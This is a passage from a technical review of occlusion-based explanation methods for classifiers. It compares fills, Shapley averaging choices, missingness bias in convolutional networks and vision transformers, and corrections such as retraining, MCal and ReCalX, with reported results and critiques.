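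a weighted sum of the border values, and each draw adds random variation around it. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that pixels relate to their neighbours in the same way everywhere in an image, so a single distribution serves every window position. It can continue a colour or a gradual change in brightness across the gap, but it can't draw an eye.

For step 4 they use the weight of evidence, the difference in log odds:

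$$\text{WE} = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2 \frac{p'}{1-p'},$$

where p is the probability for the intact image and p′ the average after hiding. This scale stretches differences near certainty. A fall from 0.90 to 0.50 counts as 3.2, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 counts as 3.5.

Zintgraf and colleagues applied conditional sampling to three ImageNet classifiers and compared it with marginal sampling, for which they took patches from the same place in other images. The conditional maps concentrated more on the object. In a picture of a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, and conditional sampling did not. This is expected by construction, because a region scores highly under conditional sampling only if it affects the classifier's output and is hard to predict from its surroundings. They judged the maps by eye and reported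 no numerical test, so their comparison does not establish whether conditional maps describe the classifier better.

They also applied it to brain scans from 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people, using a logistic regression classifier with 69.3% accuracy. Conditioning on the rough position in the brain as well as on the neighbouring values made the maps slightly easier to interpret, which fits the earlier point that normal brightness depends on location. They do not claim that the results are medically valid.

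The method is slow. A 10 × 10 window has 46,225 positions in a 224 × 224 image, so 10 draws at each position require 462,250 runs of the classifier. Explaining one image took 20 minutes on average with AlexNet, the simplest of the three networks, and 70 minutes with VGG. The approximation is also crude, because the draws depend only on a two-pixel border around the window.

### FIDO

A generative network can use the whole picture. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, filled hidden regions with CA-GAN, a network that other researchers had trained to complete photographs. They also dropped the sliding window and searched for a mask of any shape. Their method, FIDO (for "fill in the dropout region"), looks for a small set of original pixels that keeps the classifier confident after the generator has filled in everything else:

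1. Give each pixel a probability θ of staying visible, initially 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks at random from these probabilities.
3. For each mask, have the generator fill the hidden pixels to suit the visible ones.
4. Run the classifier and compute the log odds of the class, minus a penalty λ for every original pixel that stayed visible.
5. Adjust θ to raise this quantity, and repeat for about 300 batches.

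The final values of θ are the map. (The paper's printed formula puts the penalty on the filled pixels instead, which would reward keeping the entire image, contrary to the paper's stated aim.) One image takes about a minute on a single graphics processor. A high θ means that a pixel belongs to a set that is nearly enough for the prediction. The map does not show how much the output drops when a region disappears, so it is not strictly an occlusion explanation.

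FIDO allows a fairly clean comparison of fills because only the fill has to change between runs. Chang and colleagues ran it with six fills on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and scored the maps in two ways. The saliency metric is computed by cropping the image to the smallest box around the important pixels, enlarging the crop and classifying it. Lower scores are better, and a small crop that yields a high probability scores low. Localisation error is the share of images in which that box does not match a human-drawn box around the object.

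| Fill used in FIDO | Saliency metric (lower is better) | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blurred image | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of surrounding pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| CA-GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |

CA-GAN is by far the best fill on one measure and the worst on the other. A fixed box in the middle of the picture, which uses no explanation, had a localisation error of 46.9%. Chang and colleagues reply that their maps pick out small informative parts and need not fill a box drawn around the whole object. This is a reasonable defence, and the disease outlines in the previous section had the same weakness.

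In another test, Chang and colleagues replaced pixels in order of importance and counted how many it took to lower the log odds by a given amount. FIDO with CA-GAN needed the fewest. They acknowledge that the test favours maps made with CA-GAN, because it also used CA-GAN to fill the removed pixels. But maps made with the autoencoder or the local average also beat those made with the mean, blur or random colours, so this bias does not fully explain the advantage of context-dependent fills.

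FIDO's maps may be small because the generator adds parts of the object to the region it fills. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) gave the same generator 50 photographs of birds with everything except the bird hidden. The generator had been trained to fill a gap using the surrounding scene, but here it had to produce the scene from the object alone. The backgrounds it produced contained feathers and beaks. If FIDO keeps a bird's head and the generator adds more bird around it, the classifier stays confident partly because of pixels that were never in the photograph, which makes the head look more sufficient than it is.

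### Infilling added to existing methods

Agarwal and Nguyen did the reverse, using the generator to remove content. They took three existing methods and changed only the fill. The first slides a grey patch of 29 by 29 pixels across the image with a stride of 3. The second, LIME, divides the image into irregular segments, greys out random combinations of them and fits a simple additive model to the outputs. The third, MP2, is their own variant of a method that searches for a small region whose blurring destroys the prediction. They used 2,000 correctly classified images each from ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes.

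The deletion metric sets pixels to zero, from most to least important, and averages the class probability over the steps, so a lower score is better. Maps of random numbers scored 0.208 on ImageNet and 0.215 on Places365.

| Method and fill | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch, grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| Sliding patch, infilled | 39.0% | 0.177 | 0.194 |
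| LIME, grey | 28.1% | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| LIME, infilled | 26.6% | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| MP2, blurred | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.198 |
| MP2, infilled | 24.0% | 0.131 | 0.187 |

Infilling helps in every row, though the gains in localisation are small, and almost zero for MP2. Switching from the sliding patch to LIME matters far more than changing the fill in either method. The deletion results are stronger evidence because the metric itself uses zeros, so it doesn't favour the infilled maps. On scenes, the sliding patch did worse than random maps with a grey fill but better than them with infilling.

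Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-pixel patch over 1,000 ImageNet images and measured its effect only outside the box around the object, where it should do nothing. A grey patch changed the class probability by 0.09 on average and an infilled patch by 0.04. Some of the 0.04 may reflect real use of the background. The extra 0.05 probably comes mostly from the classifier responding to the grey patch as an object in its own right. Zeiler and Fergus could not separate this effect from the effect of hiding the dog's face. In LIME, which greys out larger areas, about a fifth of the greyed-out images received one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. With infilling, the labels spread almost evenly.

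Agarwal and Nguyen also tested how thoroughly each fill removes an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs along its outline, filled the hole and had another classifier identify the species. The classifier was right for 92.3% of the intact birds. After filling, it was right for 26.4% with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with infilling and 4.4% with random noise. Blurred birds were therefore about three times as recognisable as infilled ones and greyed-out birds about 1.5 times, although the paper's summary gives a factor of three for both. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but this does not show that it removes the bird most thoroughly, because a classifier can fail on a noisy silhouette either because the evidence is gone or because the picture is bizarre.

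These infilled maps use one completed image per mask. Covert and colleagues point out that this estimates an average from a single sample. If a gap could equally well have held grass or water, the score depends on which one the generator produced.

### Shapley values and the unused feature

Conditional averaging gave $x_1$ no credit in the two-feature example because its twin stayed visible. Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, are the usual way to deal with such overlaps. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, the procedure starts with every feature hidden, reveals them one at a time and credits each with the change in F at that moment. It then averages the credit over all possible orders. With d features in the set D, the Shapley value of feature i is

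$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[F(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - F(x_S)\big].$$

Occlusion uses only one term of this sum, the one in which everything except feature i is visible. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full output and the value with everything hidden, so no joint contribution is counted twice. They also take a lot of computation, since d features have $2^d$ subsets.

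The sum needs a value for every subset, so it inherits the choice of F. For the two equal features, with $f = x_1$ and the input (1, 1):

| How hidden features are filled | F, both hidden | F, only $x_1$ visible | F, only $x_2$ visible | F, both visible | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal averaging | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
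| Conditional averaging | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, revealing $x_1$ before $x_2$ raises F by 0.5, and revealing it afterwards adds nothing, so its average is 0.25. The same holds for $x_2$, which therefore gets half of the credit although the model does not use it. This is consistent with the property of Shapley values that a player who never changes the result receives nothing. The result here is F, and under conditional averaging $x_2$ does change F, because $x_1$ can be inferred from it.

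### Information in a feature or use of a feature

Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional averaging. Marginal averaging combines parts of different examples, so it has the out-of-distribution problem described in the first section. For example, a model $g = x_2$ matches f on all the data, yet marginal averaging gives all the credit to a different feature for each model. Conditional averaging explains the two models identically.

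Frye and colleagues use census data to show why this might matter. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal Shapley value of sex dropped to zero in the fine-tuned network, while the conditional values stayed similar. An auditor who relied on marginal values could clear a network that treats people almost exactly as before, presumably because other columns carry much of the same information as sex.

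They also built an artificial test with a known answer. Each example has 20 features that are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the examples, the outliers, the first five features follow the opposite value. A correct explanation of why an outlier stands out should therefore rank those five highest. For a detector with perfect accuracy, marginal Shapley values failed to rank them highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed much less often, partly because the marginal calculation splices together mismatched examples, which creates new outliers.

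The argument for marginal averaging assumes instead that an explanation should describe the model's mechanism. Covert and colleagues refer readers interested in that mechanism to interventional approaches, including the causal analysis in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing and colleagues, 2019). Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) also take this side. To learn what an input does, an experimenter sets it by hand and watches the output. The input then carries no information about the others, so they keep their usual distribution, and marginal averaging averages over that distribution. On this view, a feature that the model does not use must get zero, so 0.25 for $x_2$ is wrong. Covert and colleagues, who prefer conditional averaging, concede that crediting unused features is potentially undesirable.

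Both sides are right, because they are answering different questions. Conditional averaging shows how much knowing a feature helps us predict the output, given what else is visible. Marginal averaging shows how the output responds when someone changes the feature and leaves the others alone. In the census example, the altered network does not respond to the entry for sex, but its predictions still vary with sex. Someone checking for discrimination therefore needs conditional averaging, while an engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails needs marginal averaging.

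Conditional averaging may produce an explanation that describes the data instead of how a particular classifier works. For a perfectly accurate classifier, $F(x_S)$ becomes $p(y \mid x_S)$, which does not depend on the model. A result that Frye and colleagues offer in favour of conditional averaging illustrates the problem. They trained a classifier to predict from ten other drugs whether a person had taken LSD. Its conditional Shapley values agreed with values they obtained by training 1,024 separate classifiers, one for every subset of the ten. This agreement is reassuring for someone who studies drug use, but it should concern someone who wants to know how the original classifier works.

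People usually occlude parts of an image to find out which parts the classifier relies on, such as the dog or the lawn. Marginal averaging addresses that question, but it pastes pieces of unrelated photographs into the picture. Infilling keeps the picture natural, but it comes closer to measuring how much information about the class the hidden region adds to the rest of the picture.

### A husky in the snow

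Picard and colleagues (2025) illustrate the danger with a photograph of a husky in snow. Suppose the classifier relies on the snow. An occlusion explanation should reveal this, so a researcher hides the snow and lets a generative model fill the gap. The most plausible content to put beside a husky and any snow still visible is more snow, so the infilling restores the evidence it was supposed to remove. The classifier's output hardly changes, and the map shows the snow as unimportant.

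Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Say the probability of "husky" is 0.9 with snow in the background and 0.1 with grass, and the generator produces snow in a share q of its draws and grass in the rest. The average output after hiding the snow is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), so the score is

$$0.9 - \big[0.9q + 0.1(1-q)\big] = 0.8\,(1-q).$$

If the generator fills the hidden region with snow nine times out of ten, the score is 0.08, a tenth of the effect of replacing the snow with grass.

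Chang and colleagues expected explanations like theirs to improve along with generative models. This is reasonable to expect for artifacts such as seams, smears and stray feathers, but a better generator makes it harder to test whether a classifier relies on snow to recognize huskies. If huskies usually appear in snow, a more accurate model of photographs will more often fill the hidden background with snow. A wider window helps only partly, because the dog itself still suggests snow even when the entire background is hidden. Similarly, a language model that fills in a hidden word can restore the sentence's meaning.

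The researcher can get around this by choosing a replacement for the snow, such as grass, and having the generator fill the region with it. This removes the evidence while keeping the picture realistic. But the score is then relative to grass, just as earlier scores were relative to black or grey.

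## Black patches in convolutional networks and dropped patches in transformers

Whether the filling is grass, snow or grey, the classifier still receives a complete image. Some classifiers can process an incomplete image, which removes the need to choose a filling. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compares such a classifier with a conventional one that receives black squares. The paper uses the term *missingness bias* for the errors that black squares and similar covers cause, which are systematic shifts in a model's predictions due to how researchers hide features rather than to the loss of the information in them.

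### Why attention can skip a patch

A convolutional filter needs a number in every cell it covers. Leaving a cell out of the sum gives the same result as setting it to zero, so skipping a pixel amounts to filling it with a constant.

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts a 224 by 224 photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its layers then use self-attention, which updates each token with a weighted average over all the tokens. With S for the set of tokens present, the update for token i is

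$$\sum_{j \in S} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $v_j$ is a list of numbers computed from token j and $s_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. Nothing in the formula fixes the size of S. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the first, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4, which again add up to one. Setting the first token's score to zero would not do the same, because $e^0 = 1$ would remain in the denominator and take weight from the others.

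To hide a region, Jain and colleagues delete its tokens after the network has added position encodings, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions. This gives a value for f(x without the face), which a standard convolutional network can't provide. The value may still not mean much, because a ViT trained on complete photographs has always received 196 tokens. A set of 98 is also unlike its training inputs, and only an experiment can show whether the network still classifies such inputs reliably.

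### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues trained two networks of similar size on ImageNet, a convolutional ResNet-50 with 26 million weights and a ViT-S transformer with 22 million. They removed more and more 16 by 16 patches from each of 10,000 validation images, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the ViT. They tried three removal orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first. They ranked patches by a ResNet-50's saliency map, which they treat as a rough guide to what is in the foreground.

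When half of each image was blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions clustered in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble a grid of black squares. Predictions for Agarwal and Nguyen's greyed-out images had similarly shifted toward "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". The ViT's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes, as they had been for the intact images.

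The ResNet's individual predictions also changed quickly, even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. The saliency ranking came from a network of the same type, so it should have suited the ResNet at least as well as the ViT. Losing some background should not often change the prediction from an animal to another object, so the black squares probably caused most of these changes. The ViT kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image.

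A changed prediction can still be reasonable, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm whose most distinctive parts are hidden. Jain and colleagues therefore measured how closely each new prediction was related to the original in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original, while the ViT's remained related. In one example, the ResNet classified a partly hidden flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing, while the ViT predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

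They found a similar difference in a test closer to ordinary occlusion. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs in MS-COCO, a collection with boxes drawn around everyday objects, and checked whether the networks still listed the same other objects. The ViT's lists changed less. Some changes may be legitimate, since a person swinging an arm is evidence for a tennis racket, but both networks lost that evidence.

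### Other colours, sizes and shapes

Black is an extreme value, but the ResNet's results closely resembled those for black when Jain and colleagues filled the patches with the mean colour of the dataset, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but did not remove it. Blurring also hid less, because Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subject of a completely blurred image.

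The bias appeared with patches of 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels, but was weaker for very large ones. One likely reason is that a few large squares leave the visible part in bigger pieces and add fewer edges for the same hidden area. Using superpixels, irregular segments that follow the colours in an image, did not solve the problem. The ResNet's predictions still got much worse when Jain and colleagues blacked out 50 of the 130 or more superpixels in an image. They got similar results with other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and InceptionV3.

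Testing the ViT with black patches as well separates the effect of the network from the effect of dropping tokens. With black patches, the ViT showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced it further. Much of the gap between the two networks therefore comes from the ViT itself, so switching to a ViT gives part of the benefit even if the patches stay black. This experiment does not explain why black patches bias the ViT less.

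Dropping tokens also limits the choice of window. When a window does not line up with the token grid, Jain and colleagues drop every token it touches. A 14-pixel window that straddles a corner of the grid removes four tokens, or 1,024 pixels instead of 196. Moving the window by a few pixels may still drop the same tokens, so a small stride does not produce a finer map, as it would with a painted square.

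### LIME with eight colours

The experiments so far show that a cover can disturb predictions. To find out whether it also disturbs explanations, Jain and colleagues used LIME, the method that fits an additive model to the outputs for randomly masked copies of an image. They made 1,000 copies of each image and modelled the logit of the originally predicted class:

$$\text{logit} \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i m_i,$$

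where $m_i$ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weight $\beta_i$ is the patch's score. (They used ridge regression, which keeps the weights small when the data leave them uncertain.)

They repeated this with the eight cover colours in which each colour channel is either fully off or fully on: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they computed the Jaccard similarity between the two lists of the k highest-scoring patches, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which gives a similarity of about 0.05.

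The ResNet's explanations agreed across cover colours little more than random ones did, so changing the cover from red to blue could produce an almost entirely different list of important patches for the same photograph. The ViT's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no colour, so their reproducibility doesn't show that they are right.

To test whether the maps were right, Jain and colleagues used a top-K ablation test. They removed the k patches that an explanation ranked highest and counted how many images kept their original prediction. With a good explanation, predictions should change quickly as k increases. For each network, they compared four sets of explanations: the network's own, those of an identical network trained from a different random starting point, those of the other type of network, and random ones.

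The ViT's predictions changed most often under its own explanations, less often under its twin's, and rarely under the ResNet's or random ones. All four had roughly the same effect on the ResNet. The paper describes the ResNet's explanations as indistinguishable from random ones, but this holds only under a test that also covers patches. If any 20 black squares can change the ResNet's prediction from dog to maze, even a perfect explanation can't do much better than a random one. The maps may be bad, the test may be unable to distinguish good maps from bad ones, or both. The disagreement between colours is stronger evidence against the maps because it does not rely on this test.

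These results apply less directly to ordinary occlusion, because LIME may hide half of an image at a time, while a single 16-pixel window covers 0.5% of it. A single window can still have an effect of its own, as Agarwal and Nguyen found with their grey patch. But predictions collapse into mazes and crossword puzzles mainly with methods that hide many regions together.

### Retraining on masked images

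If black squares disrupt a network's predictions because its training images had none, one can train it on images that contain them. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for evaluating attribution methods and called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". As Jain and colleagues describe it, ROAR trains new copies of the model on images with blacked-out pixels, so that such images are no longer out of distribution during the test.

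Jain and colleagues adapted this by removing half of the patches at random during training. The retrained ResNet kept its predictions much better than the original when patches were removed. The top-K test also began to work for the ResNet, whose predictions now changed faster when patches were removed according to its own LIME explanations than according to the other three sets. Retraining the ViT with dropped tokens made almost no difference. This is the best evidence that missing tokens had not disturbed the original ViT much, even though it had never been trained with tokens missing.

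Retraining on masked images with correct labels also changes how the network responds to a black square. The network learns to predict the label from whatever is visible. At best, its output for a masked image is the probability of each class given the visible part, $p(y \mid x_S)$, which is what conditional averaging gives for a perfectly accurate classifier. The network then treats a black square as missing information, at least where it can distinguish the square from a dark object. But it also learns to make up for missing evidence, much as infilling did with the husky's snow. An occlusion map of the retrained network may therefore assign little importance to the snow even if the original network relied on it.

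The main objection to retraining, which Jain and colleagues trace to Hooker and colleagues themselves, is that the retrained network is a different model. It has the same architecture but learned from different images, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original. Someone who has to explain why a classifier rejected a scan can't do so by explaining a different classifier. The objection doesn't apply if the retrained network is also the one in use, so a developer who expects to need occlusion maps could train on masked images from the start. Retraining an existing model also takes time, about 20 hours on four graphics processors for a ResNet-50.

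### Masking inside the network

Users of convolutional networks who don't want to retrain can try layer masking, a method Balasubramanian and Feizi introduced in 2023 to keep the hidden region out of the computation. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes it as a change to the network that explicitly suppresses the influence of hidden regions.

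Masking only the input is not enough to hide a region from a convolutional network. A layer may add a constant to every sum, so an area of zeros might not stay zero. Filters that straddle the border of the hidden region also spread the effect of its edge outwards. With 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, this effect can spread one pixel further in every layer, so after ten layers it can reach everything within ten pixels of the border. Suppressing it requires intervening at successive layers.

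Even then, a filter at the border needs some number for the cells on the hidden side. The choice of occlusion value still matters, but much less, because it affects only a thin strip along the border. Sridhar and colleagues object that such changes take considerable work and suit only one type of architecture. The changes also require access to the network's internals, which plain occlusion does not.

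### Weighting by an inlier score

Another option is to keep the network and the grey patch unchanged and adjust the classifier's outputs afterwards. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), Qiu, Yang and colleagues multiply the output for each covered image by an inlier score s, an estimate of how closely that image resembles the training data. To calculate s, they compare the image's internal features in a separate ResNet-50 with a typical direction for each class and take the best match. The score is 1 for the original image and 0 for a completely grey one, with other images in between. The method therefore still depends on a constant colour, because an all-grey image sets the zero point of the score.

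Their version of occlusion replaces the usual drop in probability with

$$p(x) - s\,p(x_{\text{covered}}) = \big[p(x) - p(x_{\text{covered}})\big] + (1-s)\,p(x_{\text{covered}}).$$

The bracket on the right is the ordinary occlusion score. The extra term is largest for the regions that matter least, because the class probability stays high when they are covered. Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.9. A patch on the lawn leaves it at 0.9, and a patch on the face lowers it to 0.3. If s is 0.8 for both covered images, the lawn's score rises from 0 to 0.18, while the face's score rises only from 0.60 to 0.66. The formula therefore raises a region's score when covering it makes the image look strange. Multiplying the whole difference by s would instead lower the score in that case, which seems closer to the stated aim.

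Qiu and colleagues compared the two versions with a 50-pixel patch on ImageNet and Pascal VOC, a smaller collection with 20 classes. In the table, a lower deletion score is better, and the last two columns give the share of images where the map's highest point fell inside the box around the object.

| Dataset and classifier | Deletion, plain | Deletion, weighted | Peak in box, plain | Peak in box, weighted |
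|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.179 | 0.152 | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.183 | 0.251 | 85.5% | 80.7% |
| VOC, VGG-16 | 0.098 | 0.159 | 88.1% | 84.1% |

Weighting made the deletion score worse in three cases out of four. It improved a modified deletion score in all four, but that score multiplies the output by the same inlier score that the weighting uses, so it favours the weighted maps. The 39 people in a user study clearly preferred the weighted maps, but they judged which maps looked more accurate and complete, which they could do without knowing what the classifier had used. At least for occlusion, these results give little reason to adopt the weighting.

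### MCal and its measure of bias

Sridhar and colleagues also correct the output, but they fit the correction to data. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs with how often it does so on clean ones:

$$\text{bias}(f) = D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Here P(y) is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class y, and Q(y) is the share of clean inputs. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. If a model classifies half of the clean brain scans as "healthy" but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. Jain and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. When the clean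 predictions are spread evenly, as they roughly are on ImageNet, the divergence rises by the same amount as the entropy falls.

The measure depends only on the total number of predictions for each class. If masking changes 25 predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and 25 from "healthy" to "tumour", the bias is zero even though 50 predictions changed. The bias can also be high when the model behaves well. Suppose 60% of patients are healthy and the mask hides the entire scan. The best guess for every patient is then "healthy", and the bias is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, which is higher than for any uncorrected model in the table below. The measure therefore mixes the effect of the cover with the effect of losing information, which the definition of missingness bias is supposed to separate.

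Their method, MCal, leaves the model as it is and transforms its logits z:

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

For m classes, W is an m by m table of numbers and b is a list of m numbers, so a classifier with four classes needs only 20. MCal chooses them by minimising the cross-entropy

$$-\log\,\text{softmax}\big(R(f(x'))\big)_{c(x)},$$

averaged over pairs of a clean input x and a masked version x′, where c(x) is the class that the original model predicted for x. The correction thus learns to recover the model's own clean prediction, right or wrong, from its logits for the masked input. This objective is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which the fitting could get stuck, and the runs that Sridhar and colleagues timed took five seconds or less. Because the bias grows with the amount hidden, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate, such as a quarter or a half of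 the patches.

They tested MCal on three kinds of medical data:

- brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and breast tissue slides (BreakHis), with a ViT and black patches;
- exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA), with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the string UNKWORDS in place of hidden words;
- tables of patient measurements (PhysioNet, Breast Cancer and CTG, which records fetal heart rate), with XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, and each column's mean in place of hidden values.

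The table gives the measured bias, averaged over masking rates, from the version of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* submitted for peer review. "Other fill" means using the mean colour for images and removing the hidden words for questions. "Native support" means masked attention for the ViT and Llama, and built-in handling of empty cells for XGBoost.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Other fill | Retrained | Native support | MCal |
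|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.1700 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.1520 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
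| CTG | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining does better. Replacing black with the mean colour nearly halves the bias on chest X-rays but more than doubles it on tissue slides, so neither colour is safer in general.

Using a model's native support for missing features increased bias in some tests. XGBoost accepts empty cells, but using them doubled the bias on Breast Cancer and nearly tripled it on CTG compared with filling in the mean, probably because the training data contained too few empty cells, if any, for the trees to learn how to handle them. On brain scans, a ViT with masked attention was also slightly more biased than one with black patches. Dropping a patch from a transformer therefore does not always disturb the predictions less than covering it, so it is risky to generalise from ImageNet.

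Two results in the comparison are hard to accept. For the tables of patient data, Sridhar and colleagues describe both the uncorrected setting and the other fill as replacement by the mean, yet they report different results for the two. The submitted version also gives a bias of 0.781 on MedMCQA for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, which can't change which logit is highest, so the bias should have stayed at about 0.189. Neither problem directly affects the MCal column.

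### Is the bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artifact of the model's outputs rather than a deep flaw that requires retraining. The correction uses only the logits, so if it can recover the clean prediction, the masked image's logits must still contain the information needed to identify the tumour, even when the network predicts "healthy". The accuracy results support their conclusion more than the table does. On the brain scans, MedQA and PhysioNet, accuracy on masked inputs was comparable or better after the correction.

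The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitting almost guarantees a low bias. At the minimum of the objective, the average corrected probability of each class on masked inputs must equal the fraction of clean inputs for which the model predicted that class. Otherwise, a small change to the list b would improve the fit. MCal therefore matches class totals by design. The bias measure also uses class totals, but it counts each input's top prediction instead of averaging probabilities, so the result is close to zero but not exactly zero.

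The comparison with retraining is also uneven. MCal used a separate correction for every masking rate, while a single retrained model handled all of them. When MCal used only one correction, it typically did worse than retraining. Adding a few numbers per masking rate may still be preferable to retraining a large network, but the result doesn't show that retraining is worse at correcting the bias.

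The vision tests all used a transformer with few classes. Jain and colleagues found the worst bias in convolutional networks with 1,000 classes. With that many classes, W and b would contain 1,001,000 numbers and could easily overfit. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting is a risk with many classes and that the bias may be harder to correct in some types of model.

The explanation also describes the corrected model, R applied to f, rather than f itself. The objection to ROAR applies here too, though less strongly, because f keeps all of its weights and anyone can inspect the few numbers in R. But the correction can shrink the drop that an occlusion map is meant to record. When a mask hides a tumour, MCal still trains R to output "tumour" if f predicted it on the clean scan. R therefore learns to restore predictions after their evidence is gone, to the extent that the logits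 contain other clues.

In a plain occlusion map with one window width, every window hides the same share of the image, so MCal applies the same W and b to every covered image. If the map records class scores, b shifts every window's score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. Only W can reorder the windows, by mixing in the logits of other classes. A drift towards "healthy" distorts the ranking only if its strength varies with the window's position, and MCal can correct such a drift only where it can be detected from the logits.

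Sridhar and colleagues examined explanations on the brain scans using LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values). After calibration, the top-ranked patches alone came closer to preserving the original prediction, which helps a user who wants a small set of sufficient evidence. Removing those patches also lowered the output less than before. They count this as greater robustness, but in a test of an explanation, a smaller drop would normally suggest that the top-ranked patches were less important. Both results are consistent with a model that has become better at filling in for missing evidence.

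### Calibrating confidence

Masking an image can also make the model's confidence unreliable without changing the predicted class. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions given a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, show that models are systematically miscalibrated on the altered inputs that explanation methods create, and prove that this reduces the quality of the explanations, which matters for any occlusion map computed from probabilities.

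ReCalX recalibrates the model for perturbed inputs. An earlier workshop version, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), used temperature scaling, and the later version also selects a temperature T adaptively while computing an explanation. Suppose a covered image has logits of 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", which gives "dog" a probability of 0.98. With T = 4, the logits become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. If the intact image had a probability of 0.99, the covered region's score, which is the drop in probability, rises from 0.01 to 0.26. The region looks far more important, although the network's original logits for the covered image are the same.

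ReCalX needs validation images to set up, but it adds only milliseconds when computing an explanation. Decker and colleagues report that it substantially lowers calibration error at different levels of perturbation, makes explanations more robust, and improves their results in a test that involves retraining. In the workshop version, the maps agreed better with human judgement and with the locations of objects, but this doesn't establish that they describe the classifier more faithfully.

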